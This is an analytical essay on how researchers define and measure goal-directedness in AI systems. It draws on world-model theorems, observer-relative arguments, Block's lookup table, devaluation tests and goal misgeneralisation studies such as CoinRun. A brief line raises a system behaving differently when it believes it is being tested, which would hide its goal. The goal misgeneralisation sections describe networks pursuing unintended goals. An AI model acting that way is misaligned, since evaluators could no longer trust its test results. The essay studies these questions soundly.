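Cifuentes does simplify the goals in one respect. The either-or goals above involve very many possible sequences, since four successes in ten attempts can occur in 210 orders. He shows that goals with only two sequences are enough, such as "succeed once" or "fail five times in a row". Suppose a perfect system prefers one success to five failures in a row, but prefers four failures in a row to one success. Then p must be between about 0.245 and 0.276. For a system that doesn't choose at random, this method's error also shrinks faster with depth than the original bound.

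### What a system has to remember

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement of a low failure rate on every goal with a low average over the goals that an evaluator tests. He also allows random choices. His argument treats each test as a bet between two options. The regret on a bet, measured as a share of the best possible chance of success, is

regret = (probability of the worse choice) × (difference between the two chances) / (better chance)

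If the chances are 0.8 and 0.2, a regret of 0.03 means that the system makes the worse choice only 4% of the time. If they are 0.51 and 0.49, even a system that always chooses wrongly has a regret of only 0.04. A low average regret therefore shows that a system can tell which outcome is more likely when the difference is large, but it shows little about near-ties.

The same argument applies to memory. Suppose a light at the entrance to the maze signals where the cheese is, red for left and green for right, and is correct 80% of the time. The junction looks the same in both cases. If a system's memory doesn't distinguish "red light, then junction" from "green light, then junction", the system must place the same bet after both, although the right bets are opposite. Whatever mixture of left and right it chooses, its average regret is 0.375. So any system with a lower regret must retain something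 about the light. Here behaviour does force an inner difference, whether the system is a search program, a network or a language model, but that difference could be in a stored variable, in a network's activity, or in the text that scaffolding sends back to the model.

Simple bets reveal only which outcome is more likely. Nayebi constructs two environments with hidden states in which the best bet is always the same although the probabilities differ, so an evaluator cannot tell them apart even from perfect bets. To recover the probabilities, the evaluator has to offer the system choices between betting on each outcome and lotteries with a range of known odds. If the system prefers betting on the cheese to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% one, its choices imply that the probability of cheese is between 70% and 80%.

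Nayebi's most direct result about convergence compares two systems on the same tests. He assumes that their regret tends to zero, that the tests cover all the relevant distinctions, and that each system's memory is minimal, meaning it keeps only the distinctions that matter for confident bets. Under these conditions, the two memories must sort possible histories into exactly the same groups, though they may label the groups differently.

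The result depends mainly on the minimality assumption. Without it, one system might remember only the colour of the light while another also remembers its brightness, the time of day and everything else it has seen. Large trained networks probably retain much more than any particular set of tests requires, and the text that a language model reads certainly contains much more. The result also covers only what systems remember, not how they use it. A system that plans a route and one that follows a fixed rule for each colour could have identical memories in Nayebi's sense.

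Nayebi goes further in his discussion and expects belief-like states, specialised modules and lasting internal variables to appear across architectures as systems become more capable. His theorems partly support this, but only for tasks that reward those structures. For example, he proves that tests drawn from separate groups force a system to keep the distinctions each group requires, but this doesn't force it to keep them in physically separate modules.

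### How much information a single goal requires

Most of these results require success at many goals, but three of the four maze systems pursue only the cheese. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much someone would learn about an environment from finding out which policy is optimal for a single reward function. They assume the person starts out completely ignorant of the environment, and represent this by treating every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely.

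Learning which policy is optimal provides information about the environment equal to the number of states multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions, measured in bits. The proof relies on symmetry. If two actions swap their effects in some state, the best policy swaps them there too, so every policy is optimal in an equally large share of the possible environments. In a maze with 25 squares and four moves, there are 4<sup>25</sup> policies, and learning which is optimal provides 25 × 2 = 50 bits. The result holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, and for all the usual ways of adding up rewards over time.

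Fifty bits is very little information for a world model. A full description of such an environment, in which each move could lead to any square with some probability, requires 2,400 independent numbers. Fifty bits is also exactly the space needed to write down one of four moves for each of 25 squares, so a lookup table of the optimal policy contains all of the information. Harwood and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that optimal behaviour requires, but they make no claim about the form of that model.

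Their result also helps interpret the one about immediate outcomes. Someone who starts out ignorant and sees an optimal system choose right over left learns that right is probably better, even though the choice doesn't rule out any particular value of p. So a policy can contain some information about its environment without containing enough for a guaranteed estimate.

### A world model is not yet an agent

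Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, since any sufficiently capable system must have learned a world model. They are right that the system must contain this information, at least if it meets their conditions. But the theorem shows only that someone could calculate the transition probabilities from the actions the policy chooses when given enough goals. It doesn't require a separate component that predicts what will happen, and engineers call systems without such a component "model-free".

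A lookup table with an entry for every combination of history and goal would also satisfy the theorem, if anyone could build one that large. A list of the best first turn between every pair of towns would likewise let a reader work out much of the road map, even though the list contains no map. A mechanistic definition was supposed to distinguish the table from the search program, and the theorem cannot do this. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the system uses it to plan. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks plan with such information.

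The theorem partially supports Garrabrant's extended conjecture. If a table has the right entries for thousands of goals, information about the environment almost certainly entered its causal history, because the chance of filling it in correctly at random would be tiny. But that history need not include any planning. An engineer could try entries one after another and keep those that worked, without predicting the effect of any move.

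A goal is also missing from the conclusion, because it was already in the premises. Richens and colleagues compare three problems that each take two things and work out a third:

| Problem | Given | Worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | World model and goal | Policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | World model and policy | Goal |
| Their procedure | Policy and goal | World model |

In the theorem's set-up, the experimenter supplies the goal. A system that achieves whatever goal it receives might have no other goal, or it might have one that these tests never reveal. The theorem is therefore evidence about what a system knows, and it leaves open whether the system is goal-directed in the sense that people who worry about AI usually mean. A researcher could use the extracted world model as an input to inverse reinforcement learning, but would also need behaviour in which the system chose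 its own goal.

Assuming success gives the result one advantage over the intentional stance. An observer can often fit some beliefs and desires to a system's choices, even if the system acts at random. Because Richens and colleagues assume that the system succeeds, they recover facts about the real environment, not just a convenient description. They also describe a variant for systems with false beliefs. If a system acts almost as well as possible by its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. This variant assumes that the system has a world model, so it can't be evidence that the system has one.

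Finally, competence guarantees only that a system contains the information its tasks require. Nayebi states that no theorem of this kind can show that a system must make distinctions its goals never test. For example, the network trained with the cheese always in the same corner may need accurate information about walls, but its training never required it to distinguish the cheese from the corner.

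### Any architecture, in a world small enough to list

The theorems assume only a certain level of success, so they apply to any architecture that can take the relevant goals as inputs. Of the four maze systems as described, only the language model can readily do this, since a user can put a different goal in the prompt. But an engineer could add a goal input to the other three. The same theorems would also cover a new kind of system that met these conditions, which is an advantage over definitions that name a particular search procedure.

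An evaluator can also extract a world model without access to a system's weights and without training a new probe for each network, but she needs a list of all the states and actions and a way to phrase goals about them. Nobody can list all the states of a company's computer network or a conversation. Even the small environment in the experiment has 2,000 transition probabilities. With 100 attempts per goal, testing each value of k in turn could take around 200,000 questions, though halving the range each time would reduce that to about 14,000. A language model might also fail at the long either-or goals because of their complicated wording, even if it knew a great deal about the maze.

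Where an evaluator can apply the procedure, it supports some useful predictions, because an accurate world model contains enough information, in principle, to pursue any well-defined goal in the same environment, including untested goals. The procedure supports weaker predictions about changed environments. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to such changes can require causal knowledge that success at new goals does not, so a system could pass their test and still fail the causal test of agency. If someone blocked every corridor in the maze, a system with an accurate model of the area beyond the outer wall would have the information it needed to leave through the gap. The theorems don't establish the system's goal or whether it uses the model to plan, and whether it would try to leave depends on both.

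## The observer-relative view: the answer depends on how the system is described

Anyone who tests a system for goal-directedness must first make choices, such as which goals to try, which variables to include and where the system ends. On the observer-relative view, these choices partly determine the answer, whatever measure is used. Two observers could watch the same system, make no mistakes, and still disagree about whether it has a goal. The formal argument for this view is that even a complete description of a system's behaviour is compatible with very different goals.

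### A utility function for every behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Suppose we know what a system would do after every possible history. We can then define

U(history, action) = 1 if the system would take that action after that history, and 0 otherwise

The system gets 1, the highest possible value, at every step, so it maximises U. The construction works equally well for the search program in the maze and for a robot that only twitches.

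Shah used this against a common argument that advanced AI will pursue goals and gather resources. The argument relies on theorems which imply that a system with consistent preferences will act as if it maximised expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). But the twitching robot also maximises a utility function, and it has no use for resources.

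Finding a utility function that fits is harder if utility can depend only on the resulting state of the world, and not on the actions that led there. Even then, a function that gives every state the same value fits any behaviour. Shah agreed that there are good reasons to expect advanced AI to care about outcomes, for example because people will train it to achieve them. But this expectation rests on an assumption about how people build AI, which doesn't follow from the theorems.

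### Three explanations of one policy

Shah's construction produces a goal for every behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove the stronger result that any goal can fit any behaviour. They studied how an AI system could learn what people want by watching what they do. People make mistakes, so the observer has to infer both a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes any biases.

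Suppose that a system at a junction in the maze can turn towards the cheese or away from it, and always turns towards it. At least three explanations fit:

| What the system wants | Reward for turning towards the cheese | Reward for turning away | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
| To avoid cheese | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lower reward |
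| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Turns towards the cheese whatever the rewards are |

The planner in the last row would behave the same way with any other reward function, such as one for reaching the exit, so its behaviour doesn't rule out any goal.

Watching the system in more mazes would not show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same move in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that the observer knows the whole policy. She can move the cheese to find out whether a network is after the cheese or the corner, but no such test can separate these three explanations. The difference still matters if she wants to help the system, because she should bring it cheese on the first explanation, take the cheese away on the second, and need not do anything on the third.

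Maximum entropy goal-directedness handles this problem by assumption. It has no model like the planner in the last row, and it gives the first two explanations the same score, so the observer has to assume that systems usually do better than chance at achieving their goals. That assumption is sensible, but she can't learn it from the behaviour.

### Simplicity, and who measures it

The obvious reply is that we should prefer simpler explanations, which works well against Shah's construction. A program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts the twitching robot perfectly. A program that models the world, evaluates every action and picks the one with the highest U makes the same predictions but is much longer. The goal therefore adds nothing to the prediction, and we can say the robot isn't goal-directed. Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices relies on the same idea.

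Simplicity does less well at choosing between combinations of a planner and a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the combination, and argue as follows:

1. Every combination determines the policy, so no combination can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build the "wants nothing" explanation by adding a short instruction to follow the policy and ignore the rewards. That explanation is therefore about as simple as any.
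3. Anyone who has a sensible explanation can reverse both the reward function and the planner, which takes little more than two minus signs. A system that hates cheese and always chooses badly is therefore about as simple as one that likes cheese and chooses well.

They also conjecture that a sensible account of a human being is more complex than the "wants nothing" explanation, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The search program has no such quirks, so this is probably less of a problem for it, but reversing both parts works for it too.

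The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which their favourite explanation is the single character "0" and all the others are extremely long. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most the length of a translator between them, but there is no limit on how long the translator could be. This should matter mainly for close cases such as the thermostat, where a change of language could easily change which description is shorter. For AlphaGo's policy network, the agent and device descriptions differ in length by more than any ordinary translator could make up.

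We could instead call a system goal-directed if treating it as having a goal is the easiest way to predict it. But what is easiest depends on what the observer knows. Shah noted that for many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, and asked whether they should worry about laptops taking over the world. On this measure, a system could stop being goal-directed because an observer learned how it works, without the system itself changing.

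The problem is less serious for prediction than the proof suggests. A real observer sees only some of what a system does. She can't use "it follows its policy" to predict what the system will do in a maze she hasn't seen, but she can use "it wants the cheese". "It hates cheese and always chooses badly" works just as well for prediction. But if someone could repair the planner without changing the wants, the two descriptions would lead to different predictions, because a system that hated cheese would start to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about what others want. They infer that people share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observation.

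### This cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger

Even observers who share those assumptions have to decide how precisely to state a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse in the maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it now and eat it later. If someone separated the cheese into its ingredients, it is unclear which one the mouse would go for. One goal may add a condition to another, as winning a tennis match in under an hour adds a time limit to winning it. Rajcic and Søgaard think telling such goals apart is very difficult outside toy examples, because it requires exact definitions that nobody has.

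Experiments can answer many of these questions. An experimenter can swap the cheese for a different piece, offer bread, or feed the mouse beforehand. If a full mouse ignores cheese and a hungry one accepts bread, "an end to hunger" predicts more than "cheese" does. But each experiment distinguishes between only some of the candidate goals, and there are always more conditions to test. Some candidates are also compatible. If a mouse wants this piece of cheese because it wants food, both descriptions are correct.

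How broadly the goal is defined does affect the measurements, however, as it did when MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal in their grid. A language model could likewise get different scores for "protect this file" and "protect the project", even if every action it took served both. Two evaluators can compare their results only if they defined the goal equally broadly.

### Two mice and one piece of cheese

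Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the usual causal models contain only one agent, while everything else in the environment follows fixed probabilities. In their example, two mice share a grid with cheese at one end. Neither knows where the cheese is, but each can smell it and respond to what the other decides. Each mouse's decision then depends on the other's, so the causal diagram contains a loop. Standard causal models don't allow loops, because they calculate the probability of each event from earlier ones.

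Suppose the mice are equally fast. If A runs straight for the cheese, it wins half the time. If it first takes a step the wrong way, B usually follows, and A turns round and wins 80% of the time. An observer who treats B's recorded path as part of a fixed environment will conclude that A wasted a step, since B would have run the wrong way regardless and A could have gone straight to the cheese. An observer who lets B respond to A will conclude that the step was A's best move. Both observers have the same recording, but A looks less goal-directed to the first.

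The observer can use game theory to deal with the loop by looking for an equilibrium, in which neither mouse would do better by changing its strategy alone. But she then has to assume that the mice are either cooperating or competing, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Alternatively, she can take A's point of view and include A's model of B, which may include B's model of A, and so on. People seem to stop after two or three levels, but someone has to choose how many levels to include for the mice.

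Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the framework used to model it. They still accept such scores as a practical tool if the assumptions are explicit and the setting is suitable. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites their objections but still measures goal-directedness, including in environments with several goals. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to simulate many interacting agents and study features such as persistence, without attributing goals to any agent. Researchers would still have to choose what to simulate and which patterns to look for. The simulations could also go out of date as people find new uses for AI agents, an objection that Rajcic and Søgaard find convincing.

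### The four parts of a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, organise these choices into what they call a reference frame. They start from a definition on which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to that goal. For each of these properties, they argue, the observer has to commit to something before she can check whether a system has it:

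| Part of the frame | What the observer decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | What belongs to the system | A person holding a stick, with or without the stick |
| Causal variables | Which causes to include when asking where an action came from | A thermostat, with or without its designers |
| Principle for goals | Which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets 20°, which could have that goal or none |
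| Standard of adaptation | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs |

Kenton and colleagues had already described their own method as relative to the choice of causal variables. The last row shows why it was hard to say whether a language model's policy changes during a run. The answer depends on which changes count.

The boundary seems different from the other parts, because two observers who draw it differently may just be asking about different things. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the other three parts as well. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't define a frame mathematically or give a formal proof. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest predictive power as one possible criterion.

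### Model, scaffolding and group

For AI systems, the boundary has become the hardest part of the frame to settle, because an "agent" is now often a language model with scaffolding, or many copies of a model that exchange messages. *AgentFlow* (2026), a paper on analysing agent software, finds a common structure in the tools that programmers use to build agents. The model is one component, alongside the prompt, the memory, the actions available and a control policy. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) also draws the boundary around more than the model:

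action = π(observation, memory; model)

next memory = μ(memory, observation, action)

Here π is the agent's policy and μ is the procedure that decides what to remember. Ordinary software may carry out much of μ, but it still counts as part of the agent.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) uses its title phrase for the line between the learned model and the engineered software around it, after Descartes' division between mind and body. The model produces text, including plans and requests to use tools. The software writes the prompts, stores the memory, carries out the requests, enforces permissions, and controls when to retry or stop. The same model can be reliable or unstable depending on these details, even ones that seem superficial, such as the prompt's format.

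A simple calculation shows how much the boundary can matter. Suppose again that the maze has a junction with two exits, and that the cheese is equally likely to be behind either. The table gives the maximum entropy goal-directedness for one choice, in nats, where 0.69 is the maximum:

| System | How often it turns towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A model that guesses | 50% | 0 |
| The same model, with software that detects wrong turns and asks again | 100% | 0.69 |
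| A model that always gives the right answer | 100% | 0.69 |
| The same model, with software that reverses half its answers at random | 50% | 0 |
| A model that is usually right | 80% | 0.19 |
| Three copies of it that vote, if their errors are independent | 90% | 0.36 |

In the second row, the model contributes nothing to finding the cheese, but the whole system is perfectly goal-directed by this measure. In the fourth row, an evaluator who tested only the whole system would miss everything the model can do. In the last row, the group scores higher than any of its members. If the copies always made the same mistakes, which is quite likely for copies of one model, voting would not improve on a single copy's score of 0.19.

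A group can also have a different goal from its members. An engineer could tell each of ten copies to report whether one corridor is open, and write software that combines the reports into a route to the cheese. The group is then directed towards the cheese, although each copy is directed only towards its report. Conversely, ten copies that all head for the cheese may block one another in a narrow corridor. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* cites research by Cemri and colleagues that attributes most failures of such groups to specification and coordination rather than to the reasoning of individual members. Tests of single copies would probably miss many of these failures.

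Treating the whole group as one agent also removes one version of the two-mice problem. The copies respond to each other, so modelling one copy as a lone agent is likely to go wrong. If the group counts as the agent, the messages between copies are internal to it. The problem returns when the group deals with people or with another group.

The line between model and software moves, too. Developers increasingly train models on long tasks with tools and reward them for the result. As *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* explains, a model can then learn which tool to use, when to stop and how to recover from an error, all of which the software used to control. The whole system might behave much as before, while the model alone starts to pass tests of persistence that it previously failed. Companies may also sell the model and its software as one product, so that outsiders can't see the line. Conversely,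 an organisation could limit a model to giving advice and leave every action to people. An evaluator might then do better to treat the people and the model together as the agent.

### Velocity needs a frame too

A passenger who walks towards the front of a moving train has one velocity relative to the train and another relative to the ground. Velocity is still not arbitrary, because people who agree on a frame of reference measure the same value. Defenders of measurement can say the same about goal-directedness. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), which develops a rather unusual theory of agents, takes a similar position. Its measurements are relative to choices such as a time horizon and what counts as outside the system, and it compares systems only when those choices match.

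Abel and colleagues show that an observer has to choose a frame, but that doesn't seem to make the choice arbitrary. Two of them, David Abel and Jonathan Richens, also worked on the proof that general agents contain world models. That proof fixes the states, actions and goals at the start, and its conclusion then follows mathematically. Some frames for agency also lead to better predictions than others. Anyone who treats mouse B as a fixed part of the environment will mispredict what happens when mouse A changes its strategy.

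Another problem with the comparison is that anyone who knows the train's velocity can convert the passenger's velocity from one frame to the other, but no general rule converts a model's score into a score for the model with its software, or for a group of copies. Even in the voting example, calculating the group's score requires knowing whether the copies make the same mistakes, as well as each copy's score of 0.19. So an evaluator who changes the system's boundary usually has to run the tests again.

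### Choosing a frame for the prediction

An observer-relative definition applies to any architecture, because the observer can choose a new frame when the design changes. This makes it hard to say whether a newer system is more goal-directed than an older one. Suppose evaluators tested a model by itself two years ago and now test its successor inside a finished product. A difference in their scores could come from the model, the software or the wording of the goal. To find out, the evaluators would have to test both models with the same software and the same goal, worded the same way. This may be impossible if the company sells only the finished product, or if the old model can't use the new tools.

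Predictions are most reliable when the frame matches what is being predicted. A company that plans to run fifty copies with a shared memory should test them that way. Someone who wants to know what a stolen copy of the model could do needs to test it with other software, since the thief would not have to keep the original software. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that small repairs to the software can greatly improve a model's abilities, so a low score with one set of tools is weak evidence about what the same model will do with another.

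## Where functional and mechanistic classifications disagree, and whether it matters for prediction

Even after an evaluator has decided what counts as part of a system, which goal to test for and which mazes to use, she may find that two systems perform equally well but work differently inside. On the mechanistic view, that difference could later lead them to perform differently in a maze she didn't try. More tests could reveal this, but only if she thinks of the right one and runs it in time.

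The two ways of classifying a system give four combinations. In the table, a system counts as goal-directed by mechanism if it evaluates alternatives and the evaluation affects what it does.

| | Goal-directed by mechanism | Not goal-directed by mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed by behaviour | The search program, which compares routes and reaches the cheese | The lookup table copied from the program |
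| Not goal-directed by behaviour | A search program with a wrong map, which plans a route and walks into walls | A program that chooses its moves at random |

The classifications disagree about the lookup table and about the planner with the wrong map.

### Block's conversation machine

The best-known argument about lookup tables concerns intelligence, not goals. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that even a perfect capacity to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence. He imagined a team of programmers who list every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down whatever his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works as follows:

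1. A person types a sentence, and the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it.
2. It picks one of them at random and types the second sentence.
3. The person replies, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one, and types the fourth.

The machine could keep up its side of any conversation for an hour, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, one of its programmers had thought of it. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant until we learn that he copies each one's moves against the other.

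Block's conclusion requires less than most mechanistic definitions do. He also imagined Martians who behave like us but process information quite differently, and he thought it would be chauvinistic to deny that they were intelligent. So he only ruled out at least one process, the retrieval of stored answers, and didn't require any particular one. A definition of goal-directedness could do the same, and it would carry over to new architectures more easily than one that names the parts every agent must have. But Block admitted that he couldn't say much about the "richness" of processing that his machine lacked. Without an account of that richness, the definition would need a separate exclusion for each new kind of system that only appears goal-directed.

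*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If so, a behavioural definition could exclude the machine after all. The same reply wouldn't work for the maze, because the table makes exactly the same moves as the search program.

A more practical objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considered an estimate that there are about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Even if only 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense, a conversation of 100 sentences could go in 10<sup>1500</sup> ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. That is a fair defense of a claim about a concept, but someone who wants to predict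 what real systems will do can ignore systems that can't exist. For the maze, it is easy to work out which systems those are.

### How large the table would have to be

Suppose each maze is a 7-by-7 grid in which every square is either open or a wall. There are 2<sup>49</sup> possible layouts, or about 5.6 × 10<sup>14</sup>. The system can be on any of the 49 squares and the cheese on any of the other 48, which gives about 1.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> combinations. Three quarters of these put the system or the cheese inside a wall, so the table needs entries for only the remaining 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> or so. At two bits per move, that is roughly 83 million gigabytes, whereas a search program that handles every one of these mazes takes a few lines of code.

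A trained network with a million adjustable numbers takes up about four megabytes. If it used all of that space to store moves, it would have an entry for about one in every twenty billion descriptions. An evaluator who draws a few dozen mazes at random and sees the network take the shortest path in each can therefore be practically certain that it isn't relying on stored answers. The engineer could compress the table, for example by treating a maze and its mirror image as one, but any compression drastic enough to fit into four megabytes would itself be a method for working out moves. So a small system that succeeds in all these mazes can't be a lookup table. (The theorem that success at many goals requires a world model supports a similar inference from behaviour to what a system contains.)

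Block anticipated this kind of reply. Someone could define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an explosion in the resources required. He objected that anyone who does so concedes his point, because the definition sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He was right, but the concession is minor, because an evaluator can check the size of a file without understanding its contents.

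The argument rules out tables but doesn't establish that the network plans. In a maze without loops, a system that always keeps the wall on its left can get to any accessible square without ever comparing two routes. It also walks into dead ends, so a test that requires the shortest path would detect it. A system that heads for the cheese if the way is clear, turns back from visible dead ends, and otherwise follows the wall would be harder to detect, because it might take the shortest path in nearly every maze. If a system makes no mistakes in 1,000 random mazes, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 0.3% of such mazes, but doesn't know which ones.

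Animals rely on such habits too. Okasha describes Portia spiders, which make long detours to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way. Experiments show that they choose each move by a simple rule based on the horizontal lines they can see, although they seem to scan the terrain and plan a route. Following this rule takes them along the most direct route. Anyone who assumed the spider had a plan would presumably mispredict its path wherever the lines led away from the prey.

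Other compact mechanisms are harder to classify. In some networks, activity might spread outwards from the cheese through the open squares and weaken with distance, so that the network only has to step towards stronger activity. It would take the shortest path in every maze without representing a whole route. Whether this counts as a search depends on how broadly we define the word, but the answer makes no difference to predicting the network's moves.

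Block's second machine imitates a person by calculating the movements of every particle in the person's body, so it needs no gigantic list of answers. Block thought it arguably wasn't intelligent either. His verdict seems less convincing for goal-directedness. If the person is planning a route, some states of the simulation play the same causal role as the person's plans, and an observer could rely on the same predictions for both.

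### A planner that fails

The planner with the wrong map has the opposite problem. Its search works perfectly, but its map shows every wall one square too far to the left, so it keeps bumping into walls. A behavioural score might hardly distinguish it from the program that moves at random, but the difference would become obvious once someone corrected the map.

A system may also lack the means to act. Block distinguished a disposition, which is what a system will do in response to each input, from a capacity, which is what it would do if certain internal conditions were also met. A paralysed person keeps the capacity to answer questions but has lost the disposition. To describe the capacity, we have to mention internal states, such as whether the nerves to the muscles work. A behavioural definition that allows for inability therefore depends partly on facts about the system's internals.

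*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports signs of such a planner in a real language model. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, moved through a grid one step at a time towards a goal square. Its moves were optimal 97% of the time in 7 by 7 grids, but only 79% of the time in 15 by 15 grids. The researchers used probes to reconstruct the map that the model seemed to have in its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map.

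This suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than weak goal-directedness. The figure is hard to interpret by itself because, with only four possible moves, some wrong ones will look right on an inaccurate map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better overall than they fitted the reconstruction. Still, the explanation can be tested, because it predicts that the model should make fewer mistakes if it gets the same information in a form it can represent more accurately.

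A system that behaves differently when it believes someone is testing it could also have a goal that its test results don't show.

### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists have a behavioural test that separates two mechanisms in animals. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it wants the food and has learned that pressing produces it. Or it may simply have a habit of pressing whenever it sees the lever, which past rewards have strengthened. While the food remains attractive, the rat behaves the same way in either case. An outcome-devaluation test can tell the two apart:

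1. The rat learns to press the lever for food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food worthless to the rat, for example by pairing it with illness.
3. She puts the rat back with the lever, delivers no food, and counts how often it presses.

A rat that was pressing to get the food should now press less, whereas a rat pressing out of habit should carry on. The experimenter withholds the food in the last step because otherwise a rat could press, taste the food, dislike it and gradually lose the habit, even if the food had never been its goal.

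Okasha reports that the psychologist Dickinson used two criteria for goal-directed action: the animal must be sensitive to the reward's current value, and it must be able to learn when food comes to depend on a different action. The second criterion is close to Kenton and colleagues' causal definition of an agent. Dickinson argued that rats meet both. Okasha agrees with critics who find the second criterion too strict, because an animal could act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to work out what each possible action would lead to. He also doubts that any explicit list of behavioural criteria will be enough, because inner representations are connected to behaviour too indirectly.

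For the maze systems, the devaluation test works well only if something can change the value of the cheese. A user can tell the language model that the cheese is poisoned and see whether it still goes there. The search program would keep going to the cheese, because its goal is a fixed line of code that no maze description can alter. So a planner can fail the test. A lookup table could pass it if the maze descriptions included whether the cheese was poisoned and the engineer had filled in entries for both cases.

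A table of stored responses doubles in size with each fact that could independently change the best move, so ten such facts multiply it by 1,024. If a small system responds correctly to many combinations of changes, including ones it has never encountered, it is very unlikely to be relying on stored responses. Testing a few well-chosen changes can therefore tell us more about the mechanism than observing thousands of ordinary runs.

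The grid experiments with GPT-OSS-20B included a loosely similar test. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This isn't a proper devaluation test, because nobody had first trained the model to collect keys in these grids and then made them worthless. The result also doesn't fit neatly with either of the two explanations for the rat's behaviour, since the model left the key alone in most runs.

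### When the coin moves

A system can pass a devaluation test and still have a different goal from the one its makers think it has. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from the left end of a level past enemies and obstacles to a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it, the network usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

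The same thing happened in mazes. A network trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Another was trained to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had apparently learned to look for the colour.

A single record of success is therefore compatible with several policies. Langosco and colleagues describe three for a small grid with a fixed start and a fixed goal, and they applied Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices to the resulting paths:

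| What the system has learned | What happens after a change | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|
| To reach the goal | It finds the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |
| To reach the place where the goal used to be | It goes to the old place when the goal moves | 0.9999 |
| To repeat one path | It gets stuck when its starting point moves | 0.07 |

Before any change to the starting point or goal, the path received a probability of 0.9999 whichever of the three policies had produced it. Moving the starting point revealed which policy had memorised the path, and moving the goal distinguished the other two.

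Even after the coin has moved, a count of successes can be misleading, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a network with the standard training collected the coin in 59.13% of the levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The network's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava better. The evaluator has to check whether the coin's position affects where the agent goes.

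More varied training often prevents the problem. Langosco and colleagues got much better results in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to make the network go for coins anywhere. In the maze, however, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the network stopped relying on location.

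In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a few unusual levels may not be enough to prevent a system from learning the wrong goal. They call a level distinguishing if a system could pursue the wrong goal perfectly in it while doing badly at the intended one. Suppose that total rewards range from 0 to 1 and that 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. A network that ignores the cheese then loses at most 0.01 on average, and an imperfect training procedure may never correct such a small loss. In their experiments, standard training produced the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, both in a maze where the cheese was usually in a corner and in a game with keys and chests. When the cheese was usually on a dish, 1% was enough.

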